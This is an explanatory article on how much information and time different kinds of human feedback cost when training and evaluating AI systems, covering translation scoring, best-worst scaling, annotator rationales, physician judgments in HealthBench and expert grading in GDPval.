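In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method with professional translators, using English texts and videos that nine systems and a human had translated into Japanese.

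| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated segment | Average difference between two people's scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

Annotators took 31% less time per translation when they saw three translations at once than when they saw one, and their scores were closer together. They only had to read the original once for all three. But they also marked about a fifth fewer errors, which accounts for some of the time saved, so the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Zouhar and colleagues had expected that spotting a mistake in one translation would help annotators find it in the others, but the lower error counts don't support this.

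A strong translation on the same screen lowered the other translations' scores by about half a point on average. This has little effect on the final ranking if the software mixes the systems at random.

Two systems scored higher than the professional human translation in all four set-ups, whereas professionals judging the 2020 translations had ranked every human translation first. The gaps between the best systems are now much smaller than the disagreements between annotators. With three translations on screen, the top two systems were 0.6 points apart, while two people scoring the same translation differed by 17 points on average. Organisers can only detect such a small gap by averaging many scores.

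Marked errors also carry less information when systems rarely make mistakes. *North Small Translate* (2026) described WMT's 2024 test as nearly solved for languages with plenty of training data. If 90% of segments contain no error, learning whether a segment has one provides at most 0.47 bits. WMT's organisers had already selected harder texts for 2025, which makes each judgment more informative without changing the annotator's task.

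### Picking the best and the worst of four

Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere introduced in 1991, is a quicker way to rank items than putting them all in order. The annotator sees a few items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst.

Suppose someone is asked which of the words "delighted", "pleasant", "dull" and "awful" is the most positive and which is the least. If they pick "delighted" as the most and "awful" as the least, then "delighted" ranks above the other three, and "pleasant" and "dull" both rank above "awful". This settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of "pleasant" and "dull" unknown.

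With four choices for the best item and three for the worst, there are 12 possible answers, which carry at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. This is less than five bits, even though the answer settles five pairs, because some of those pairs follow from others. A full ranking of four items has 24 possible answers and carries at most about 4.6 bits, one more because it also gives the order of the middle two.

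Each item appears in several groups of four. Its score is usually the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst, so scores run from −1 to 1.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared this method with ratings. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the ratings, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, the researchers made twice as many groups of four terms as there were terms, and ten people judged each group. Each method therefore used about 64,000 answers.

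To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the answers in half, ranked the terms using each half separately, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with words like "might" or "should" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 0.79 | 0.17 |

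The gap was largest for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong". There were only 83 of these, and their true scores may be close together, so small errors could reorder them. But people also disagreed more about them when using the scale. It's hard to decide whether to rate "nothing wrong" a 1 or a 2, and much easier to say that it's more positive than "awful" and less positive than "delighted".

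Workers were not very consistent with themselves on the rating scale either. When they rated the same term twice, they gave a different score 37% of the time, and did so more often when more time had passed between ratings.

The same number of answers may not take the same amount of time. In this study, workers saw each term 20 times for the ratings and 80 times for best-worst scaling, because every best-worst answer involved four terms. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure the effort, but they note that a rating also requires some comparison, because the person has to keep it consistent with the scores of other terms.

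Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers as rating did to reach a reliability of 0.95, so it saves time at that level if each answer takes less than 3.3 times as long as a rating. In the word-labeling study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, picking one word out of four and labeling it took 1.5 times as long as labeling one word, and ranking all four with a dividing line took 3.9 times as long. Choosing a best and a worst probably takes somewhere between those times, so best-worst scaling seems likely to save time with single words.

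Longer texts may reverse this. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) used best-worst scaling for whole tweets. With paragraphs, people would spend most of their time reading, so comparing four could take nearly four times as long as rating one. Best-worst scaling would then take more time than ratings to reach the same reliability, unless its advantage was bigger for paragraphs than for words.

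### What relative judgments remove and what they lose

A simple model explains why relative judgments can be more reliable:

rating = person's offset + person's stretch × quality of the item + random error

Lenient people have a higher offset than strict ones, and people who use the whole scale have a larger stretch than those who stay near the middle. When one person compares two items, the offset cancels out and the stretch can't change which item ranks higher, so only the random error can reverse the order.

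These differences can be large. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, where experts agreed more on comparisons than on ratings, each expert's average rating fell between 2.30 and 3.65 on a five-point scale. One expert gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of the paintings, and another to 81%. The experts differed this much even though they could all look at example paintings for each score throughout the task.

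The experts' rankings were also closer to the group's when they came from comparisons. On average, an expert placed a painting 5.4 positions away from its place in the group's ranking of 50, compared with 6.6 positions for ratings. This distance varied less across experts, with a standard deviation of 0.99 for comparisons and 1.34 for ratings.

Some personal habits still affect comparisons. One expert never called two paintings equal, while another did so in about a quarter of comparisons. People apparently have different thresholds for noticing a difference, and experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

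Comparisons lose the absolute level of quality for the same reason they remove the offset. Zhao and colleagues, for example, compared paintings only within categories, so the comparisons can't show whether the landscapes were better than the figure paintings. The researchers restored the scale with three to six paintings from each group, chosen because the experts agreed on their ratings. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores then gave nearly identical results. A project may therefore need only a few reliable ratings to give a set of comparisons an absolute scale.

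The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about seven, mainly because each expert compared 612 pairs but rated only 50 paintings. Each comparison took roughly 42 seconds and each rating 34, with five qualities to judge each time. The experts probably compared more pairs than necessary, since rankings built from a model's answers had stabilised well before 612 pairs.

One expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's ranking and took about seven hours. Ratings by three experts had a correlation of 0.91 with their own panel's ranking and took less than an hour and a half in total. The 0.91 overstates the agreement, because the three experts made up most of the panel of five. In an hour and a half, though, one expert can compare only about 130 pairs.

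## Asking annotators for reasons: what is gained per minute

An annotator who compares two long texts may read for several minutes and then give an answer that carries at most one bit of information. By then the annotator also knows a good deal about why one text is better, so asking for reasons might provide much more information for little extra time.

Suppose exactly one of eight features decides which answers a person prefers, and the learner considers all eight equally likely. Four of the features favour answer A and four favour answer B. An error-free choice rules out four features, which gives the learner 1 bit. If the person also names the deciding feature, the learner gains 3 bits in total. Asking for the reason therefore yields more information per minute if the person names the right feature and takes less than three times as long to choose and give a reason as to choose alone.

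### Turning highlights into training pairs

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for reasons when judging long answers from a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Annotators saw a demanding question, a source document such as a news article, and two answers based on it. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each highlight, such as "it's too wordy" or "it lacks depth or useful detail". Then they chose the better answer. On average they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer, with almost four reasons for each.

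The same language model then improved each answer in steps:

1. It received the answer, the source document, and the annotator's highlights and reasons.
2. It rewrote the first disliked passage, changing the surrounding text only where necessary.
3. It went on to the next disliked passage, and continued until none were left.
4. The researchers paired each version with the one before it and marked the newer version as better.

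Unlike the translation system trained on error markings, this model supplies the replacement text itself.

A comparison alone took 419 seconds and produced one training pair. The full protocol took 455 seconds, 9% longer, and could produce about 10.4 pairs: one from the comparison and 4.7 from each of the two answers. That is about 44 seconds per pair, more than nine times as fast as the comparison alone.

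### More pairs were not the main benefit

The researchers trained the model on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the results on 40 new questions. The scores are Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

| Training data | Pairs | Score | 95% interval for the difference from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
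| Plain comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | (best model) |

The 169-point gap between plain comparisons and stepwise edits means that people would prefer the answer from the model trained on stepwise edits about 73% of the time. The interval is 51% to 81%, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny. When a language model judged 2,898 comparisons, the gap was larger, at 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291.

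CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, because some kinds may be more useful for training than others. Their results support this, since using all 1,303 stepwise pairs instead of 277 raised the score by only 14 points, well within the uncertainty. The pairs from one answer also overlap because they all come from a single reader.

The same warning gives the benefit of the extra 9% of time as a rise from 1612 to 1634. But the model that scored 1612 had also learned from highlights. The fair starting point is the 1465 from plain comparisons, which makes the rise 169 instead of 22.

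### What the reasons add and what the model adds

The 169 points combine the effects of the highlights, the reasons and the model's rewriting. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to test a model that rewrote its answers without any human marks and another that saw the highlights but not the reasons. They tested neither. As future work, they list several versions that require less work from annotators, including one without reasons and one with only the one or two passages people feel most strongly about.

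The rewriting may account for much of the gain. A language model can often find weak passages in its own answer, and a pair of answers that differ in one passage shows more clearly what to change than two unrelated answers do. But the rewrites were useful only in comparisons. A model trained to imitate the final versions scored 1377, no better than the original model.

Reasons can help even when no person writes them. For *RationalRewards* (2026), a language model wrote reasons for 80,000 existing human preferences about images. The resulting system needed 10 to 20 times less data, which the paper attributes to knowledge already in the model that wrote the reasons. If a model can supply most of the useful reasons, it may be hard to justify spending even 36 seconds of an annotator's time on them.

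### Why the extra time was so short

Annotators probably spent most of the 419 seconds reading the question, the document and both answers, and choosing between the answers. They have to do this whether or not they give reasons, so giving reasons adds relatively little time.

Still, 36 seconds is surprisingly short for about ten highlights and 40 ticked boxes. It allows about 3.5 seconds to select each passage and tick four boxes. Highlighting probably replaced some of the rereading people would otherwise have done to make up their minds. The researchers also excluded unusually long times to remove breaks and distractions.

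Short items don't offer this time saving. Labeling a single word took 4.4 seconds in the study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, so even a reason that took 3.5 seconds to give would add about 80% to the labeling time. The time also depends on the form of the reason. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, explaining a judgment aloud took several times as long as making it.

### The first test, on film reviews

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko timed four people judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, with and without highlighting the phrases that showed it. Highlighting made the task take 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long. The person whose time rose most had been the fastest without highlighting, at 28 seconds per review, and so had little reading time during which to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues cite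 this paper as evidence that giving reasons adds little burden, but its timings don't support that claim.

The highlights did teach the classifier a lot. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then required, for a positive review,

score of the review − score of the copy ≥ μ

where μ is a fixed margin and a higher score means a more positive review. For a negative review the signs are reversed. This directs the classifier towards the words that mattered to the annotator, out of more than 17,000 it could use.

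With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The next table also shows estimated annotation time, with a plain label counted as one unit and a label with highlights as two.

| Reviews | Reviews with highlights | Accuracy | Units of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 86.9% | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2% | 1,200 |
| 800 | 800 | 89.3% | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5% | 1,600 |
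| 1,600 | 800 | 91.7% | 2,400 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 92.2% | 3,200 |

For the same 1,600 units, highlighting 800 reviews gave slightly better accuracy than labeling 1,600 without highlights, but the test set had only 200 reviews, so the difference is fewer than two reviews. Highlighting half of the reviews is the better plan because it gives almost all of the benefit in much less time. But for the annotator who took 4.5 times as long, even highlighting half (the second row) would take 2,200 units, more than 1,600 plain labels.

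One of the researchers made all the highlights used for training and already knew the correct label for each review. Other annotators' highlights might have been less useful. Human highlights may be unnecessary, since *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that computer-generated ones helped just as much.

### One explanation can label thousands of examples

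A written explanation can state a rule that applies to many texts, while a highlight concerns only one. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, used such explanations to find, for example, which people in news articles are married to each other. An annotator might mark two people in a sentence as married because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. A program converts the explanation into a rule, and discards the rule if it gives the wrong label for the annotator's own sentence or the same label for every sentence. The remaining rules label thousands of new sentences. Where they conflict, a statistical model gives less weight to rules that often disagree with the others, and a classifier learns from the resulting labels.

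On average, 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 plain labels. The table compares their F-measures, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Kinases (a type of enzyme) that act on proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

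Hancock and colleagues report that explanations made training 5 to 100 times faster, but these figures are based on the number of answers rather than the time spent giving them. Because an explanation takes twice as long as a label, the speedup in annotation time is roughly 2.5 to 50 times. The explanations for the chemical task came from rules that other researchers had already written as computer code, so that result is weak evidence of what an annotator could write in the same time.

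The researchers also used between 773 and 2,796 labeled examples per task to tune the classifiers, so a project that had to collect those labels too would save much less. For the married-couples task, it would need 2,796 labels plus 30 explanations, instead of 2,796 plus at least 3,000 more labels, which cuts the saving from 50-fold to about twofold.

Much of the benefit came from the unlabeled sentences. Averaged over the three tasks, the F-measure was 30.2 with 60 labels and 46.6 with the rules. It was 37.1 when the researchers gave the classifier the same rules as extra inputs but didn't use them to label new sentences. Explanations are therefore most valuable when there is plenty of unlabeled text and a simple rule is often right. The rules are only approximate, and a large enough set of plain labels still worked better.

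### Reasons can improve answers even if nobody reads them

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, found another benefit. Crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and in one version of the task they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their judgment. The researchers first looked only at the judgments.

| | Judgment only | Judgment with an excerpt |
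|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per page, experienced workers | 27 | 29 |

If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, a judgment that is right 65% of the time carries at most 0.07 bits of information, and one that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28. Experienced workers took only 7% longer when they gave an excerpt, so the information per minute may have risen almost fourfold. That figure combines the accuracy of all workers with the speed of the experienced ones, who had done at least 20 pages and supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers took noticeably longer to give excerpts, so a short project may gain less.

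Having to find a supporting excerpt forces people to look at the page and removes most of the reward for clicking at random. The effect would probably be smaller with careful professionals.

The excerpts themselves were also useful. Accurate workers tended to choose similar passages, and when the researchers dropped judgments whose excerpts had little in common with the others, the combined accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. Second workers who were shown a first worker's judgment and excerpt corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones.

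### Recent preference data with reasons

Reasons might help a learner infer a reward function from comparisons, because two options usually differ in many ways. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, therefore ask people which option they prefer and which features they like. The harder test is whether reasons help more than improvements that take no human time.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot's routes, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They also tried penalizing learned rewards that were very large or changed abruptly between steps. Three people then judged the trained robots without knowing which was which. The two columns of results are for a low and a high weight on the learned reward.

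| Reward learned from | Preferred, low weight | Preferred, high weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 33% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 80% |

Reasons alone helped a great deal, but the penalty did at least as well, and adding reasons to the penalty did not improve these judgments further. There were too few judges for small differences to mean much. A study can easily overstate the value of reasons if it compares them only with a basic learner.

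In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran a larger test. About 900 people made 20 choices each, either between responses to moral dilemmas or between films. A language model first identified ten considerations that might matter, such as privacy or emotional depth. Limiting the learner to these required no extra answers from anyone and improved its predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with limiting it to ten random dimensions.

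Some participants also saw the reasons the system had inferred from each choice and could keep or remove them. This added 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no detectable effect for films. Letting people adjust each reason on a five-step scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The feedback helped most after only a few choices, so asking for reasons early and then stopping might save time. The study doesn't report how much longer each version took, so the gain per minute is unknown.

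### People may not know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report accurately why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist.

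Wu tested something similar with 50 people who compared answers from AI systems. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to point out the swap 91% of the time, and many praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. They could no longer see both answers, and many of their preferences may have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference, and recommends checking whether each person answers consistently.

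Wrong reasons can remove most of the information that reasons add. In the example with eight features, suppose the person names the right feature half the time, and otherwise names one of the other three that favour the chosen answer. The reason then adds 0.2 bits to the comparison instead of 2. Asking for it would still increase the information gained per minute if the comparison took 9% longer, but not if it took twice as long.

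How much a false reason harms learning depends on how the learner uses it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treat highlights as evidence about the hidden weights behind a person's judgments, so a false reason leads the learner to infer the wrong weights. CH-Wang and colleagues only need a highlight to identify a passage that the model can improve, whether or not that passage would have decided the comparison. Their annotators also highlighted the text before choosing, so they had less opportunity to invent a justification afterwards. The extra accuracy from requiring excerpts doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true.

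Asking people whether the reasons look right is a poor check. In the film experiment, participants preferred the description of their tastes that used the reasons they had kept, although it predicted their choices no better.

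## Physicians and health answers: how expertise changes what to ask for

Different kinds of feedback take different skills. To demonstrate a task, a person has to be able to do it. To correct an output, they have to notice a fault and know how to repair it. To compare two outputs, they only have to recognise the better one. This suggests that novices should compare, while experts can usefully do all three, provided that judging takes less knowledge than doing. In medicine that isn't obvious, because a wrong answer can sound as convincing as a right one.

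### Judging answers against criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests language models on 5,000 conversations about health. As feedback, physicians wrote their own answers, wrote criteria for scoring other answers, and judged whether models' answers met criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the conversations, which have 41,180 criteria in total, typically 12 each. About 85% of the criteria apply to a single conversation, and about 30% describe something an answer should avoid.

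*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how consistently physicians judged answers. Of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench, 186 judged answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree in 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is about 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If their errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, they were right about 87% of the time and each judgment carried about 0.22 bits of information.

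Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The experts who rated Chinese paintings differed far more in how they used their five-point scale, probably because it leaves more room for personal habits than a yes/no question about one narrow point. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also found that criteria written for a particular case ranked doctors and AI systems more consistently than did several broad ratings, such as how clearly they explained things.

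Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked details that the patient could have supplied, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Adding the missing details to a question may therefore improve reliability at less cost than paying another physician, although most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

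A language model can also do some of the judging. Borgohain and Mariathas note that GPT-4.1 agreed with HealthBench's physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Physicians' time may therefore be better spent writing criteria than applying them.

### When the draft is better than the expert's own answer

Demonstrations and corrections lose value as models improve. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, surgeons wrote one answer from scratch, produced a second by editing a GPT-4o draft, and produced a third by telling the model in words how to change its draft.

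| | Writing | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 52.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 |
| Drafts the surgeons changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Seconds per answer, changed drafts only | – | 50.2 | 85.3 |
| Characters per answer | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Ratings of "harmful" | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They considered both kinds of drafted answer more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the ones written from scratch. Of the "edited" answers, 76% were GPT-4o drafts that the surgeons had left unchanged. Nobody rated the original drafts of the other 24%, so the study can't show whether the edits improved them.

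Training GPT-4o to imitate the surgeons' own answers would probably have lowered its ratings, but the surgeons didn't necessarily know less than the model. One said it was hard to remember everything when listing what patients should and shouldn't do. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians also rated their colleagues' answers below those of every AI system. The gap was larger for completeness than for accuracy, and the paper attributes it to lack of time. A demonstration contains only what the expert remembers and has time to type, whereas an expert reading a finished answer can recognise a good point without recalling it.

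The ratings may also have been too high for long answers. The surgeons often shortened the drafts because they thought patients wanted brief answers, and no patients took part in the study. HealthBench has a similar weakness because its scores depend on criteria that physicians listed, and a 90-character answer can't satisfy a dozen of them even if it tells the patient what they need to know.

Corrections were still useful where the draft was wrong. GPT-4o told patients that no needle would go into their eye, and a surgeon changed this to say that some steps do use needles. It also advised six hours without food, which is right for a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually need only two. When fewer drafts need correcting, each correction takes more of a surgeon's time, because the surgeon still has to read the other drafts. Editing took about 67 minutes and produced 34 changed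 answers, or about two minutes per changed answer, more than twice as long as writing an answer. Reading a draft and leaving it alone took about 21 seconds. If only one draft in 20 needed a change, each correction would take about seven and a half minutes.

Leaving a draft alone is also weak evidence that the expert agrees with it. One surgeon kept a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair after a week, despite normally recommending two, because it was "not completely wrong". A system that treats every accepted draft as a demonstration will learn from its own choices as if the surgeon had made them. Good drafts don't always save time, either. Three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) rated an AI system's drafts about as highly as their own writing but reported no significant time saving, because they still had to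 check everything.

Researchers seem to find much more editing by experts when they estimate it than when they observe it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies to patients' messages with clinicians' own replies. Even the best models reduced the expected editing by only 25–26%, according to JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*. The task was harder than answering general questions about cataracts, because each reply had to suit one patient's medical record. The method also assumes that clinicians would delete every sentence they wouldn't have written themselves, although the surgeons' behaviour suggests that they would keep many.

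A correction can also make a good answer worse. Medical Economics reports that in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA that physicians who correct a consistently stronger AI system are likely to reduce its accuracy. Their essay is an opinion about patient care, but the same risk applies to training data. Once a model is usually right, the people training it can't assume that a corrected answer is better than the original.

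### Judging better than one can write

Meta's developers reached a similar view about ordinary writing. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many of them initially preferred demonstrations because each one contains more information. But annotators varied in how well they wrote, and the model learned from the bad answers as well as the good ones. Imitation also limited the model to what the best annotators could write. Annotators could still choose between two answers that were both better than anything they could have written, much as people who can't paint can appreciate art.

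The developers offered this as an explanation of their results but didn't test whether the same people judged better than they wrote. The comparison with art also doesn't hold for factual questions, because someone who doesn't know how long to fast before surgery can't tell that "six hours" is wrong, however well they judge prose.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *ClinAlign*. They collected 7,034 health questions, mostly from a public website where users choose between two models' answers, and had three physicians judge each pair of answers again. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians matched the original users' choices 60–64% of the time.

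If everyone's errors were independent, a physician picked the better answer about 82% of the time and a user about 69%. A physician's comparison then gave at most 0.31 bits of information and a user's about 0.1, so comparisons from people without medical training are useful, but it takes about three to match one from a physician. Asking more users won't remove a mistake that they share, as happened when crowd workers and professional translators ranked the same translations differently. Some users may also have cared more about tone or clarity than the physicians did, in which case their different choices weren't mistakes.

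After the physicians compared each pair of answers, GPT-5.1 drafted criteria explaining the majority's choice, one physician suggested changes, and another checked the result. Physicians accepted three-quarters of the sets of criteria after one round. The whole process took 632 hours at $24 an hour, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 for each pair of answers.

Training a small model with these criteria raised its score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. Imitation had done worse in a pilot experiment. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 HealthBench's criteria and the physicians' answers, had it write 9,000 example answers, and trained the small model to copy them. Its scores improved on the questions it had trained on but not on 2,000 others. The two experiments used different questions and training methods, so they don't prove that criteria are better than demonstrations. Both also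 measured success with HealthBench's own criteria, which favours a model that has learned to cover the points physicians tend to list.

Judging against written criteria may not require the most senior experts. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians judged the same Chinese medical answers. Most of the first group were still in specialist training, while everyone in the second was fully qualified. The groups agreed substantially overall, but agreement was poor in about 5% of cases for some models' answers and 28% for others'.

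### Choosing between teachers

If people differ in skill, a learner can also choose whom to ask. The usual choice model gives each person a single rationality coefficient, β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the question as well. β is high when both options lie within the person's speciality and falls as the options move away from it. A heart specialist might choose reliably between two treatments for an irregular heartbeat but almost at random between two treatments for a rash.

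The researchers simulated four teachers with different specialities. A simulated walking robot reached an average reward of 259 when the learner chose teachers at random, and 890 when the learner chose the teacher with the highest β for each question. In a pole-balancing task the reward rose from 396 to 756, but results varied so much across the five runs that this difference could be due to chance. Some questions paired behaviour from two specialities, so no teacher was well suited to answer them. Comparing more similar attempts avoided this, but could also produce questions from which the learner could learn little.

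These gains are an upper limit because the simulated learner knew every teacher's β, which a real learner would have to estimate from the teachers' answers. Expertise can also be hard to detect in real data. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench's physicians agreed more when judging questions in their own speciality. However, they had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases that person judged, so they could easily have missed an effect.

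The most accurate teacher isn't always the most informative. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) studied teachers who want the same thing but have different values of β. As in the work of Skalse and colleagues, only a teacher who sometimes errs reveals the size of a preference. The next table shows this for two questions the learner might have about options A and B, each with two possible answers that the learner considers equally likely.

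| What the learner wants to know | Bits per answer, β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A or B is better, if the gap is one point | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Whether A is better by one point or by three | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The careful teacher is far better for the first question but useless for the second. Barnett and colleagues therefore have the learner calculate, before each question, which teacher would improve its estimate most. They tested this on restaurant recommendations, with 21 simulated teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. The learner asked the most accurate teachers first and moved to less accurate ones as it became surer which restaurants were better. It ended with better estimates than learners that always asked the most accurate teacher or chose one at random.

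The benefit in the table is real but small, since even the best teacher for the second question provides only 0.07 bits per answer. It also depends on people making more mistakes when the options are closer. A novice who doesn't know that two drugs interact will choose the dangerous prescription just as confidently when it could kill the patient. A learning system can't infer how far apart the options are from errors caused by ignorance, so this result is not a good reason to replace physicians with novices.

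### Sending experts the cases that models dispute

Experts use their time better if they see only the cases where they are needed. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between models to find these cases. Two education experts were developing instructions for labelling what tutors do in mathematics lessons, with 30 possible labels. Six language models from different companies applied an early version of the instructions to 6,595 statements by tutors. The researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of the six answers, scaled from 0 if all the models agreed to 1 if all six gave different answers.

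The experts then gave feedback on the disputed cases in three ways, and a model used it to improve the instructions. The last column shows how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other statements.

| Feedback from the experts | Hours per expert | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None, early instructions | 0 | 53.4% |
| None, a model rewrote the instructions | 0 | 53.1% |
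| Editing the model's rewritten instructions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Answering the model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelling 60 disputed statements and giving reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Six months of labelling, discussion and revision | About 300 | 57.8% |

Correcting the instructions barely helped, even though these experts had written the originals. They had to imagine which statements a rule would get wrong before they could repair it, but they could label a statement just by recognising what the tutor was doing and saying why. They also rated the mental effort of labelling at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5 for editing and 7 for answering questions. Even experts may therefore teach more by judging well-chosen cases than by correcting instructions.

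The table overstates the time saved. The experts gave their feedback after the six months of work, so the 2.8 hours drew on what they had learned in the previous 300. They also did the labelling last, after practising with the other two methods. Their labels could change the rules for 24 of the 30 categories, while most versions of the other methods changed fewer. None of the methods used randomly chosen statements, so it's unclear how much the models' disagreement contributed. Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that all six models make, so an expert who sees only disputed cases can't correct them.

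## GDPval: the cost of comparing professional work by strong models

Language models can now produce work that would take a professional most of a day, and an expert may need more than an hour to judge one piece. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports how long both the work and the judging take. It presents OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, in which experts give feedback mainly by comparing pieces of work.

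### Grading a day's work

GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, all mainly computer work, ranging from software development to audio engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

In one task, the sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage. The plan must show every microphone, amplifier and floor speaker, number the speakers anticlockwise from one side, and list which voices and instruments go to each. The drummer, for instance, wants to hear both singers.

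Graders were experts in the same occupation, who read the request and any attached files, then ranked two or more deliverables. They weren't told which were by models and which by a human expert, but the style sometimes gave a model away, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

| | Doing the task | Reviewing a deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 404 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Average cost | $361 | $86 |
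| Where the time comes from | Experts' own reports, which other experts checked | Software that timed the graders |

The costs are the times multiplied by the median US wage for each occupation, so they probably understate what such experienced people would charge.

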